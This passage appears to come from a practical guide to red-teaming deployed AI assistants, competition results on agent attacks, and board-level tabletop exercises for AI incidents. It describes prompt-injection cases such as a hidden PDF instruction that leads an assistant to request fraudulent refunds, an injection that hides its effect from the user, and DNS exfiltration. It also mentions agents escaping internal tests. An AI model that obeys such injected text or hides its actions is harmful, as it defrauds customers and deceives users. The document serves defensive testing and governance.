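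They then test the controls without the model. They send invented refund requests directly to the payment system and search the document index with different customers' credentials. If the payment system pays a refund that matches no charge, the bank has found a serious flaw before anyone writes a prompt injection.

Next, the testers attack through the assistant. They take known attacks from public collections and adapt them to the bank, because a generic attack will not mention refunds or account numbers. They try hidden instructions at every entry point. When they plant a document, they use a route that a real attacker could use, such as the complaint form, so that the test includes the software that imports and indexes it. They vary the wording and format to find out whether the filters recognise only familiar phrases. They test long conversations separately, since a model that refuses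 a request in the first message may accept it by the tenth.

A model can respond differently to identical input, so the testers run each attack many times and report how often it succeeds. Suppose hidden text in a PDF attached to a complaint email leads the assistant to request a refund to a stranger's account in 7 of 50 runs, and the payment system pays 3 of those 7 refunds. An attacker who sent 1,000 of these emails could expect about 60 payments. OWASP advises testers to assume that attackers already know the attack, and not to dismiss a severe outcome because it is rare.

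The logs show three causes. The email filter scans messages but not attachments. The model followed text in the PDF as if it were an instruction. The payment system skips its check on the receiving account for refunds below €50, and all three payments were below that.

The payment team should repair its check first, because a working check will block the payment however the attacker persuades the model. Scanning attachments is also worthwhile, but it will stop only the attacks the scanner recognises. The bank cannot retrain the developer's model, but it can rewrite its own instructions to the model and report the attack to the developer.

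After the repairs, the testers repeat the original attack and try new variations. The assistant may still request the refund in 7 of 50 runs, but the payment system should now reject all 7. The testers also repeat the legitimate refunds, because a repair can disrupt ordinary service.

The bank then adds the PDF attack to a permanent set that it reruns whenever it changes the model, instructions, tools, permissions or document sources. It also has to add new attacks from time to time, because attackers' methods improve even when the product stays the same.

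### Lessons from more than 100 products

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had completed over 80 operations covering more than 100 products. Simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically optimised ones, or better. Optimised attacks usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products do not give. In one operation, a model that accepts both images and text usually refused illegal requests in the text, but often complied when testers placed the same kind of instructions on top of an image.

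The most effective attacks often combined several weaknesses. In one product, testers used prompts in a language rare in training data to discover the names of internal functions. They then used hidden instructions to make the product write a script that ran those functions and extracted private user data.

The team also found conventional software flaws. One application that used AI to process video had a flaw that did not involve the AI model. It relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could upload a specially made video file that made the application send requests to internal resources outsiders should not be able to reach. The product's engineers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

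Bullwinkel and colleagues use their open-source tool, PyRIT, to try more attacks than people could by hand. It generates variations of prompts, runs attacks and scores the answers. People still have to decide which risks matter and judge answers in specialised fields such as medicine, where AI graders are less reliable. People also have to recognise new kinds of harm. The team sees this as the main difference between red teaming and benchmarks, which compare models on harms already defined.

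The last of the team's eight lessons is that securing an AI system is never finished. Since no product can be perfectly secure, the practical aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. This standard is sensible for refund fraud, where the gain can be measured in money. It is less helpful against someone who wants to embarrass the bank and does not care about the cost.

### How often attacks on AI agents succeed

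Microsoft's lessons come from experience rather than measurement. The best public measurements of how often attacks succeed come from competitions in which many people attack the same agents.

Gray Swan and UK AISI ran a red-teaming competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how almost 2,000 participants attacked agents built on 22 frontier models. The organisers created 44 simulated deployments with tools and rules, and offered prizes for making the agents break those rules. In one example, a participant persuaded an AI medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. AI graders judged the attempts first, and experts from the UK and US government institutes could review appeals.

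Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or roughly 3.4%, breaking every model repeatedly. Indirect attacks, through material the agent reads, succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks through the chat. For forbidden actions, the gap was even wider, at 36.8% against 4.2%. These session rates are not comparable with the 3.4%, which is a share of single attempts. The gap suggests that the bank's testers should put more effort into testing emails and documents than the chat window.

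In Gray Swan's next competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an attack usually counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. This added requirement matters for any product test. In one scenario, text in a marketing email led an assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A user who saw only the summary would have had no reason to suspect anything. This is why the bank's failure criteria refer to system records.

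In this competition, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Real attackers usually know less, but they can send one message to thousands of agents.

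The comparison between models helps a company choose one. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that robustness differed sharply between models, and that more capable models were not consistently more robust. Attacks that beat the strongest model worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on strong ones.

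This last result shows that testing with public attack collections can be misleading. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, a model with downloadable weights, but on none of the closed models. If the bank used one of those closed models and tested it only with these attacks, a pass would be almost no evidence that its application was secure.

A live bug bounty, which pays people for attacks that work, avoids this problem because participants write new attacks for the models they are testing. For the Claude Sonnet 5 system card (June 2026), Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a one-week bounty with 11 new scenarios in coding, computer use and other tool use. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, and each could submit one successful attack per scenario and model. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 0.19% of the time, compared with 1.41% for its predecessor,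 Sonnet 4.6, and 14.29% for the weakest model in the bounty. Anthropic tested its own models without the extra protections in its products, but the other companies' models in the bounty may have had such protections.

The bounty's success rate includes the failed attempts participants made while searching for an attack, so it mostly measures how hard attacks are to find. An attack that has worked once is much more reliable. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

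Anthropic also tested Sonnet 5 with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, and with attacks by professional red teamers on agents that use a web browser. The following results are for Sonnet 5 with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons before it acts.

| Setting | Attempts | Success rate without safeguards | Scenarios broken without safeguards | Success rate with safeguards | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
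|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 1.46% | 4 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The results look different when counted by scenario rather than by attempt. In the coding test, only 0.31% of 8,000 attempts succeeded, but those successes, about 25 in all, broke more than a sixth of the scenarios. The bank is deploying one product rather than an average of 40, so it needs to know whether its assistant resembles one of the scenarios that broke.

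A stronger attacker later succeeded much more often on the coding test. Gray Swan trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 scenarios. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the new version succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 19.47% of attempts, up from 0.3%, and at least once in 36 scenarios. Probes that inspect incoming material for injected instructions reduced the rate only to 15.76%. Anthropic regards the test as much more favourable to attackers than real conditions, because Shade trains on the scenarios it later attacks. Even so, the increase shows that a low score can depend heavily on the attacker used.

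Organisers now repeat these competitions because old attacks become less useful. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan has held its indirect injection competition six times since late 2025. The report also describes a three-week public bounty against production agent harnesses. Using production harnesses makes competitions more like application tests, but these harnesses do not include a particular bank's documents, permissions and payment rules.

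### What a narrow test offers and what it misses

Because the bank tests for only three threats, it can test its assistant before every release, which would not be possible if it tested for every conceivable harm. Each failure also has a clear owner, so the payment team can repair the refund check without waiting for the bank to agree on a general view of AI risk. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies problems, and product teams have the resources to repair them, so a finding that belongs to no product team may not be repaired.

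Narrow tests are also easy to repeat. The bank can run the same PDF attack 50 times before and after a repair and compare the results. Bunq and Blue41 could confirm their repair because they were looking at one attack on one assistant. These are strong reasons to keep a test narrow, but a narrow test can miss serious failures.

An attacker may use a route that the testers left out. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how prompt injection could expose customer records through weaknesses in the AI agents that Salesforce sells to businesses. The data could leave through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Computers make DNS requests constantly, and an attacker can hide stolen data inside the name being looked up. The bank's testers could check every reply and link the assistant produces and still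 miss this route. Limiting which records the assistant can read would reduce how much data an attacker could steal.

Changing the model can also invalidate earlier test results. In Gray Swan's stronger coding test, 19.47% of attack attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5, compared with 90.93% against Opus 5, a later and larger Anthropic model. A company that switched from Sonnet 5 to Opus 5 for better performance could have made its product much easier to hijack.

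An application sometimes switches models in the middle of a task. Fable 5.1, like Fable 5, passes some cybersecurity and biology requests to the older Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 56.87% of attempts. All of the successes came from answers by Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A test of Fable 5.1 alone would therefore have found no successful attacks, even though users of the product were exposed to them.

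AI applications can cause harm without an attacker. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, research by the data security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents did so. Cyera sells protection against such damage, and the cases show that the problem is real but not how common it is. Microsoft's team tests for accidental harm by imitating ordinary users as well as attackers. In one operation, testers played people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who intended to harm themselves, to see how a chatbot would respond. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when a user gets it by accident than when an attacker works to produce it.

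The bank's three threats all involve someone with bad intentions, so they don't cover honest mistakes. A confused customer might describe the wrong purchase, and the assistant might refund it. The payment system would approve this refund because it matches a real charge and goes to the right account. To find such mistakes, the bank needs to test the assistant with ordinary, ambiguous requests and have a person involved who knows which refund the customer wanted.

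Adding every possible route and mistake would destroy the advantages of a small test. The better remedy is to report coverage, which means stating what the testers attacked, how thoroughly they attacked it and what they left out. OWASP recommends setting minimum coverage before the test begins and listing untested threats in the results, on the principle that "coverage gaps are findings". For the bank, the record might look like this:

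| Area | What the testers did | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Customer emails | 40 attacks in messages and attachments, 50 runs each | Emails in languages other than English |
| Internal documents | Permission checks with three customer accounts, and 10 planted documents | Documents that suppliers send automatically |
| Refunds | Direct requests to the payment system, and 20 attacks through the assistant | Attempts to pressure the staff who approve large refunds |
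| Outgoing data | Checks of replies and links | DNS requests |
| Ordinary use | 30 legitimate refund requests | Ambiguous requests and repeated requests after a system error |

The record should also include the date, the model version and the configuration, including any older model that may answer in place of the main one. The product's owner can then decide whether to test each gap before launch, remove the feature that creates it or accept the risk. For example, if the bank cannot test supplier documents in time, it can launch the assistant without access to them.

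## How a tabletop exercise for boards and senior leaders works

The bank's assistant may leak data because of a flaw that careful testing missed. The bank's leaders would then have a few hours to make decisions they may never have faced, unless they had practised them in a leadership tabletop exercise.

The discussion may take only two hours, but the organisers do much of their work before and after it.

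### Choosing the decisions and the players

Organisers should choose the decisions that directors will have to make before writing the story, because a dramatic story about an AI system out of control can take up an afternoon without requiring a director to decide anything. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offers ready-made tabletop packages that organisations can adapt. In its handbook for planners, CISA (2023) covers the abilities to practise and the objectives first, then the scenario and the discussion questions.

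The invented bank wants its leaders to practise four decisions:

- whether a problem with the assistant is serious enough to take to the board
- whether to switch the assistant off, and who can give that order
- what to tell customers, the regulator and the press before anyone knows the cause
- who takes command if the chief executive is out of reach

Each decision needs an objective that the players can fail to meet. "Improve awareness of AI risk" is a poor objective because any discussion would achieve it. A better one is for the players to name, within ten minutes, the person who is authorized to switch off the assistant and the document that gives that person the authority.

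The players should be the people who would make these decisions in a real incident. At the bank, they are the chair of the board, the directors who lead the risk and audit committees, the chief executive, the chief risk officer, the senior lawyer, the head of communications and the executive responsible for the assistant. An engineer who knows the assistant also attends to answer factual questions.

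The bank also has to decide whether to invite the company that supplies its model. A supplier's representative would give more realistic answers, but the directors might be less frank about the contract and whether they trust the supplier. For a first exercise, the facilitator can play the supplier.

### What directors practise

Directors oversee a company and its executives run it, so an exercise for the board needs different questions from one for technical staff, even when both start from the same leak scenario.

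| Event | Technical responders decide | Directors decide |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends a customer someone else's balance | Which logs to save and how to reproduce the error | Whether the board needs to be involved, and how often it wants news |
| Engineers can cut the assistant's access to accounts | How to cut it without losing evidence | Whether the executive in charge is acting fast enough, and whether to overrule them |
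| The model supplier cannot explain the error | What to test and which records to request | Whether the bank can go on relying on this supplier |
| Nobody knows the cause | Which explanation to check first | What the bank can truthfully tell the public |

Directors with a technical background may try to diagnose the fault. The facilitator should then bring them back to the decision, because in a real incident they would be distracting the engineers and neglecting their own job.

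The authority to shut down an AI system is a good subject for a board exercise because the board is usually too slow to use it. Directors may need hours to gather, while an AI assistant answers emails every minute. The board should delegate this authority in advance to someone who is always available or has a deputy who is. In the exercise, the directors find out whether they have delegated it, whether that person knows, and when they would step in.

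Directors also have a legal reason to practise. *The Board's AI Risk Moment*, from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a US membership organisation, warns that regulators begin by reconstructing what governance the company had, what it knew and how oversight worked. It also lists lawsuits over directors' duty of oversight as an emerging risk. Even a board that makes a sensible decision is in a weak position if it can't later show what it knew and why it acted, so the exercise should include record-keeping.

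NACD Northern California's *Board-Level AI Crisis Preparedness Dinner* lists useful questions from an evening session for directors, including how quickly management can brief the board and what makes an AI incident material (important enough that the company may have to disclose it). Others are whether the company's insurers cover AI failures, whether it already has contacts in law enforcement, and how it would decide on a ransom demand. The session leaders came from a law firm, an insurance broker, a communications firm and a digital consultancy, all of which may sell services to companies in a crisis. This may explain the attention to insurance and outside advisers, but a board still needs to be able to answer the questions.

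### Why AI incidents need their own scenarios

Many companies already rehearse their response to cyberattacks, which also prepares them well for some AI incidents. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026, Axios) describes a campaign against South Korean financial organisations in which a hacker allegedly used AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. The AI made the attacker more capable, but the victims still faced an intruder and stolen data. A board that has practised for a conventional data theft would recognise most of the decisions it had to make.

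The bank's assistant could instead cause harm without an intruder. Brown (2026), in *The Board's Role in an AI Incident*, an article for NACD, argues that boards rehearse the wrong scenario because they expect AI incidents to look like cybersecurity incidents. Brown, a security adviser at Microsoft who also sits on corporate boards, expects people to ask a board "Why was this system allowed to act this way?" rather than whether the board responded quickly. Brown slightly overstates the contrast, since prompt injection is both an AI failure and a cyberattack, and regulators do care about speed. But the question is worth rehearsing because the answer depends on decisions the board made months earlier.

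An AI failure differs from a typical break-in because its cause may stay unclear for days. The same strange reply could result from an attacker's hidden text, a change to the model, a badly written instruction or an ambiguous request, and engineers may not be able to reproduce it. The scenario therefore has to give leaders who are used to waiting for a diagnosis practice in acting without one.

The bank also depends on an outside supplier for the part that failed, and it may not know that the supplier has changed the model. The supplier therefore has some of the most important facts, but it also has its own lawyers, a reputation to protect and many other customers asking the same questions.

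Finally, the failure may never meet the definition of an incident in the bank's cybersecurity plan. Suppose the plan requires staff to inform the board after a confirmed intrusion or once a problem affects 500 customers. An assistant that sends three people the wrong balance meets neither condition. Customer service could apologise to the three customers and close their cases while the assistant kept making the same mistake.

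Brown therefore recommends clear, written escalation thresholds so that companies do not overlook ambiguous AI failures. The bank might require staff to inform the chair of the risk committee when any of the following happens:

- The assistant discloses one customer's data to another, even once.
- It moves money and staff cannot explain why within four hours.
- The supplier reports a fault or an unplanned change in the model.
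- Staff see the same unexplained error three times in a week.

If such thresholds are too low, directors will receive a stream of minor reports and stop reading them. An exercise is an easy way to test a threshold, because the organisers can give the players a few borderline cases and see which ones they would want to know about.

Brown also wants each company to make one board committee responsible for AI incidents, choosing one with the necessary authority and technical expertise. At the bank, the audit committee might claim responsibility for a data leak, the risk committee for a model failure, and a technology committee for both. Brown recommends that exercises test the escalation thresholds, the committee's decision-making and the readiness of the company's records.

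US agencies have also begun to treat AI failures as a separate kind of incident. In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency listed ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. A scenario writer can check an exercise against these stages, since many exercises end at the response, before participants decide when to switch the system back on.

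### Writing the scenario, the injects and the questions

The scenario needs an explanation that the facilitator knows but the players do not. Without one, the facilitator has to invent answers during the discussion and may contradict earlier ones. The explanation also has to be technically plausible, or the players will spend their time arguing that it could never happen. The engineer who maintains the assistant should check it before the exercise and keep it secret.

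Each inject should make the players take one of the chosen decisions without something they would like to know. It also has to work whatever they decided earlier. For example, if an inject is about whether to shut the assistant down and the players have already done so, the facilitator needs a second version in which branch managers demand it back.

People behave differently when they can't wait. An outside deadline, such as a journalist's publication time, keeps the discussion from ending in an agreement to gather more facts. The facilitator can move the scenario forward several hours between injects, but should tell the players how much time they have for each decision.

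The best questions require a name, a time or a document as an answer. "Who would you call, and what if they don't answer?" soon shows whether a process exists, whereas players can easily answer yes to "Do we have a good process for this?" When a player says that the technical team will handle something, the facilitator asks who on the team will do it, by when, and how the board will know that it worked. The facilitator should not suggest answers or reward players for guessing the hidden cause.

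A separate observer takes notes, because the facilitator will miss things while running the discussion. The observer records each decision, the time, who made it, the authority they relied on and the facts they assumed. The observer also records disagreements, even those the group settles quickly. A specific note such as "14:20: two people each believed the other would call the regulator" is more useful than "Good discussion of communications" because it describes a problem the organization can correct.

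### A two-hour exercise at the bank

In this scenario, the assistant answers about 6,000 emails a day, including some from accountants who each manage several customers' accounts. The bank has verified these accountants, so the account system correctly lets the assistant look up any of their clients. Before the supplier updated the model last week, the assistant would ask which client an accountant meant if a request for "the balance" didn't name one. Now it sometimes guesses, and its reply goes to everyone copied on the email, so some clients have received another client's balance.

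Only the facilitator and the engineer know that no one has attacked the bank and that every lookup was permitted. The facilitator spends ten minutes on the rules and the opening situation, then presents four injects and keeps the last 25 minutes for the debrief.

| Inject | Decision it forces | Missing information | What the observer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minute 10 (09:10 in the scenario).** Three customers have received someone else's balance. The security team sees no sign of an intruder. | Whether to inform the board now, and who leads the response | Whether this is an attack or an error, and how many replies are wrong | How long the players take to name a leader, and whether they use a written threshold or improvise |
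| **Minute 30 (11:00).** Staff have found 40 wrong replies. An engineer could cut only the assistant's access to accounts, but has never tried it on the live system. | Whether to shut the assistant down, cut its access or leave it running | Whether the partial cut would work, and whether other functions are also failing | Who gives the order, on what authority, who objects, and what conditions they set for a restart |
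| **Minute 55 (14:00).** The supplier mentions last week's update and wants two days to investigate. A journalist has a screenshot and will publish at 17:00. | What to tell customers, the regulator and the journalist | The cause, the final number of customers, and whether the supplier's other clients have the same problem | The exact words the players agree on, any claim they cannot support, and who will contact the regulator |
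| **Minute 75 (17:30).** The chief executive has boarded a nine-hour flight. The chief risk officer is next in line, but approved the assistant's launch. The test record from that time lists ambiguous requests as untested. | Who takes command, and whether the chief risk officer can lead a response that will examine their own decision | The limits of a deputy's authority, and whether the board knew about the gap in testing | When someone takes command, whether the others accept it, and whether anyone can find the record of the launch decision |

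At the first inject, a player who follows the bank's cybersecurity plan will leave the matter with customer service, because three wrong replies are far below the plan's threshold of 500 customers. The observer should record this as a fault in the plan, not a mistake by the player.

The partial cut in the second inject relies on a procedure that no one has tried, though it looks like an easy compromise because the assistant could go on answering general questions. If the players choose it, the facilitator says nothing more until someone asks whether it worked, and then replies that the engineer needs 40 minutes to confirm it. If no one asks, the observer notes that the board assumed the leak had stopped.

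In the third inject, the players are tempted to reassure people. They might draft a statement that calls the leak "an isolated technical error" without knowing whether it is isolated, technical or an error. The facilitator can ask for the evidence behind each claim. A safer statement says what the bank has confirmed, what it has switched off, what customers should do and when the bank will give its next update.

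The senior lawyer should also point out that, under EU data protection law, a company normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator after it becomes aware of a personal data breach. The players may disagree about whether the bank became aware when the first customer complained, when staff confirmed the error or when the board heard about it. It is better for the lawyer to settle this before a real leak happens.

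When the fourth inject arrives, the chief executive stops taking part. The chief risk officer may know the assistant better than anyone else present, which is a reason to leave them in charge, but they have an interest in how the bank explains the launch. One solution is for the chief risk officer to lead the technical response while a director who had no part in the launch oversees the inquiry and the public statements. The facilitator then asks Brown's question about why the bank allowed the system to act this way. An honest answer would be that someone decided to launch with a known gap in testing, and the players have to find out who decided and what that person wrote down.

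### From the debrief to the corrections

The debrief starts immediately, while the players still remember what confused them. The facilitator asks each of them which decision they were least prepared to make, and reveals the hidden cause only after everyone has answered, because players who know it tend to talk about whether they guessed right. The most senior person should speak last, since few executives will contradict a chair who has just called the exercise a success.

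The last three steps in CISA's handbook are drafting the after-action report and improvement plan, holding an after-action meeting, and distributing the final version. At the meeting, the people who will have to make the corrections can object to their assignments before the report is final. Someone who first learns of a task from the final report may lack the budget or authority to do it.

The bank's improvement plan might contain these entries:

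| Finding | Correction | Owner and date | Evidence of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold for informing the board missed three wrong replies | Add thresholds for AI failures | Chief risk officer, 30 days | Staff sort ten sample cases correctly |
| Two executives each thought the other could order a shutdown | Name one person and two deputies | Chair of the board, next board meeting | All three can state their powers without help |
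| No one had tried to cut the assistant's access to accounts | Run a drill on a copy of the system, then on the live one | Head of engineering, 60 days | The time the cut took, and a log showing that lookups stopped |
| The supplier had no deadline for answering | Negotiate one, and require notice of model updates | Head of purchasing, contract renewal | Signed terms and a test call to the supplier's emergency contact |

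The last column is important because organisations often consider a problem corrected once they have written a new document, but a revised plan that no one has read would fail in the same way as the old one.

A board committee should review the open corrections until their owners have finished them. Some months later, the organisers can repeat the parts that went badly, but with different details, because players may simply remember the answers to the original scenario.

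### What CISA did with its lessons

CISA's AI exercises show how an organiser can turn discussion into a working document. The agency ran two through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with companies and other government bodies. The first, in June 2024, lasted four hours, according to the news outlet CyberScoop.

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* gives four objectives. CISA wanted to explore what participants could share with one another about a cyber incident involving an AI system, and to examine how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident. It also wanted to find weaknesses in company and government response plans, and to assess what government, industry and international partners needed from one another.

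CISA has published the scenario of the first exercise for others to use. A board that uses it will need to write its own questions, because the exercise's objectives are about cooperation between organisations. They don't include the authority to shut a system down, succession of command or a board's duty to oversee its executives.

Clayton Romans, then associate director of the JCDC, told CyberScoop that part of the work was to establish a common vocabulary. Some AI companies were new to this kind of cooperation, while others had worked with the JCDC for years. He also said that an incident can threaten an AI system or another system that an AI has created. Participants who do not agree on basic terms may report different events as "the AI incident".

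The agency used the lessons to draft a playbook for cooperation on AI security incidents. In the second exercise, it tested the draft with AI companies and with operators of critical infrastructure that were adopting AI. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. When players misunderstand a step, the writers can change a draft more easily than a finished plan. The bank could likewise test its new escalation thresholds while they are still in draft.

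In *Thoughts*, a post on a personal blog, Lucas called the exercise valuable and well run but found "information sharing" too broad a problem to solve, because there are many kinds of information and many possible relationships between those who give it and those who receive it. Lucas wanted organisers to ask what information each participant lacks and what would give others a reason to provide it. The same objection would apply if the bank wrote in its report only that the supplier should "share more information". The bank needs to say which logs it wants, how quickly, and under which clause of the contract.

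CISA's future role in this work is uncertain. In November, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* that the agency was not part of the new White House AI task force. Experts warned that without CISA, the task force could have trouble working with critical infrastructure operators, who were among the participants in the second exercise.

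### Who rehearses AI crises now

Politicians have begun to take part in exercises that involve AI. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes one in July 2026, in which members of the US House of Representatives discussed how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan. Because AI was the attacker's tool, the exercise prepared the lawmakers for a faster or larger cyberattack, but not for a failure of a domestic company's own AI.

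In October 2026, Curi reported that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through a broader scenario, the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, power or water. The cause might be a malicious user or a group of AI agents that escaped from a company's internal tests. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

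Their planning is mainly about politics. The executives expect a public revolt against AI, and they want to influence the laws Congress would then consider. According to Curi, the work focuses mostly on educating members of Congress. This is a legitimate subject for scenario planning, but a company could prepare thoroughly for congressional hearings and still not know who has the authority to withdraw a model from use outside working hours.

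OpenAI told Axios that it holds "preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and that it does not regard these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. In that statement, OpenAI did not commit to a schedule, say whether directors take part, or promise to publish or act on the lessons. OpenAI's system cards describe how it tested its models, but outsiders have no comparable account of how its leaders rehearsed for a crisis.

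*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of governments. This report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, uses public records to assess how well 24 countries had prepared for AI risks. Four of the results concern emergencies.

| Ability | Share of countries with relatively stable arrangements |
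|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Responding to incidents, recovering and learning from them | About 40% |
| Sharing warnings across borders and exercising jointly | Under 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |

Governments seem better prepared to notice AI risks than to deal with an incident. To get one of the top two ratings for incident response, a country needs an emergency plan that covers AI and practical experience, which can come from either an exercise or a real incident. The figure of about 40% therefore does not mean that ten of the 24 countries have held AI exercises.

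The result for cross-border work is stronger evidence about exercises. Both of the top ratings require a country to have joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since January 2024, and at most seven of the 24 countries reached them. More countries may have joined such an exercise, because the ratings also require an agreement to share information about AI risks or joint safety guidance with a foreign institution.

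Qiao and colleagues recorded "no" whenever they found no public evidence, so secret exercises do not count. Their criteria also do not distinguish a discussion among ministers from a drill for technical staff. Reports from APCERT, a network of computer emergency response teams in Asia and the Pacific, are one of their main sources, which suggests many of the exercises were for technical responders. The share of governments whose senior leaders have rehearsed an AI crisis could therefore be smaller than the ratings indicate.

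The report recommends learning from public health, where countries already rehearse for emergencies together. In April 2026, the World Health Organization ran Polaris II, a simulation of a major disease outbreak that tested how countries share information, mobilise staff and coordinate across borders.

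## What each exercise needs in people, time, access and money

The bank's directors can complete a tabletop exercise in two hours, and its testers can test the assistant in two or three weeks. A developer red teaming a frontier model before release needs dozens of people and a lot of computing power for a month or more. Each exercise also needs something that is hard to buy at short notice.

Expertise is the scarcest resource in a pre-release red-teaming campaign. Few people can judge whether a model's advice on a laboratory procedure would work, and few can break safeguards that have survived earlier campaigns. These experts also need early access to the model, because if they find a universal jailbreak the day before launch, the developer must either delay the release or launch with a known weakness.

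An application test needs someone who knows the product and a safe copy of it. Outside testers know how to attack language models, but probably only the bank's payment team knows that the payment system skips a check on small refunds. The copy has to match the live assistant but use invented customers and no real money, and building it can take as long as the attack itself.

The hard part of a leadership tabletop is getting eight busy people into one room and preparing a scenario worth their time. When CTAA, a US association for community transport, sought a consultant for a cybersecurity tabletop, much of the work it listed was preparation. The consultant had to study existing documents, tailor the content to the results of a participant survey, and write situations that would change with participants' responses.

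### Published prices

Two published price ranges for AI red teaming come from companies that promote their products or services alongside the figures. The blog post *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work*, from the research and advisory company Forrester, advertises Forrester's full report and guidance sessions. Aona AI published its range with an offer to try its AI risk product.

State contracts give firmer figures, because suppliers have agreed to them. CDW Government's *RFP 4350* (2024) is a price list for Mississippi. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *Price List 8010B Cybersecurity Professional Services* caps the hourly rate each supplier may charge public bodies under a statewide cybersecurity contract that began on 10 August 2026.

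| Source | Work covered | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester | AI red teaming, from basic automated testing to the full stack | $25,000 to $200,000 |
| Aona AI | One AI red-teaming engagement of two to four weeks | AU$15,000 to AU$80,000 |
| Aona AI | Continuous testing by software and people | AU$3,000 to AU$15,000 a month |
| CDW Government | An ordinary penetration test of one application | $21,200 |
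| North Carolina Department of Information Technology | Penetration testing for a public body with more than 1,500 devices on its network | At most $213 an hour from Kyndryl and $385 from Accenture |
| North Carolina Department of Information Technology | Help with incident readiness for a public body of the same size | At most $249 an hour from Kyndryl and $485 from Accenture |

Forrester does not explain in the post how it arrived at its range, so the figures are best treated as a consultancy's estimate. The low end, $25,000, would buy little human work. At Kyndryl's maximum hourly rate for penetration testing, it pays for about 117 hours, or three weeks of one person's time. At Accenture's, it pays for 65 hours. Buyers should ask how many hours of human testing a quote includes.

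The same hourly ceilings give a rough estimate of the price of a tabletop exercise. A consultant who spent 50 hours preparing, running and writing up the exercise would cost at most $12,450 from Kyndryl or $24,250 from Accenture. CISA's ready-made packages can reduce the bill, but someone still has to adapt them to the organisation.

These prices exclude pre-release campaigns, which cost far more. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of one dollar per GPU hour, that would cost at least $700,000, which is three and a half times the top of Forrester's range and excludes pay for human testers.

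*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) notes that AI companies have rewarded outside experts with prestige, job opportunities or free use of their models instead of money. Companies have also used volunteers and low-paid contract workers, often overseas. A budget that relies on such labour understates what the work costs and may exclude experts who cannot afford to work for free.

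### What the EU code asks of developers

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, released on 10 July 2025, sets out what evaluators of the riskiest models should receive. The code is voluntary and, as CSET explains, helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance in other ways, and the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026.

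The terms on resources are in the third appendix of the English text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They apply to the developer's own evaluation teams and to independent outside evaluators.

| Resource | What developers who sign the code agree to provide |
|---|---|
| Staff | Teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Suggested qualifications include a relevant PhD, a widely used evaluation method of one's own, or three years' work in the field. |
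| Access to the model | Adequate access, including, as appropriate, the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Information | The model's specifications, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results, as appropriate |
| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the evaluation, with 20 business days as an example |
| Computing | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats |
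| Engineering | Support that includes finding software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is |

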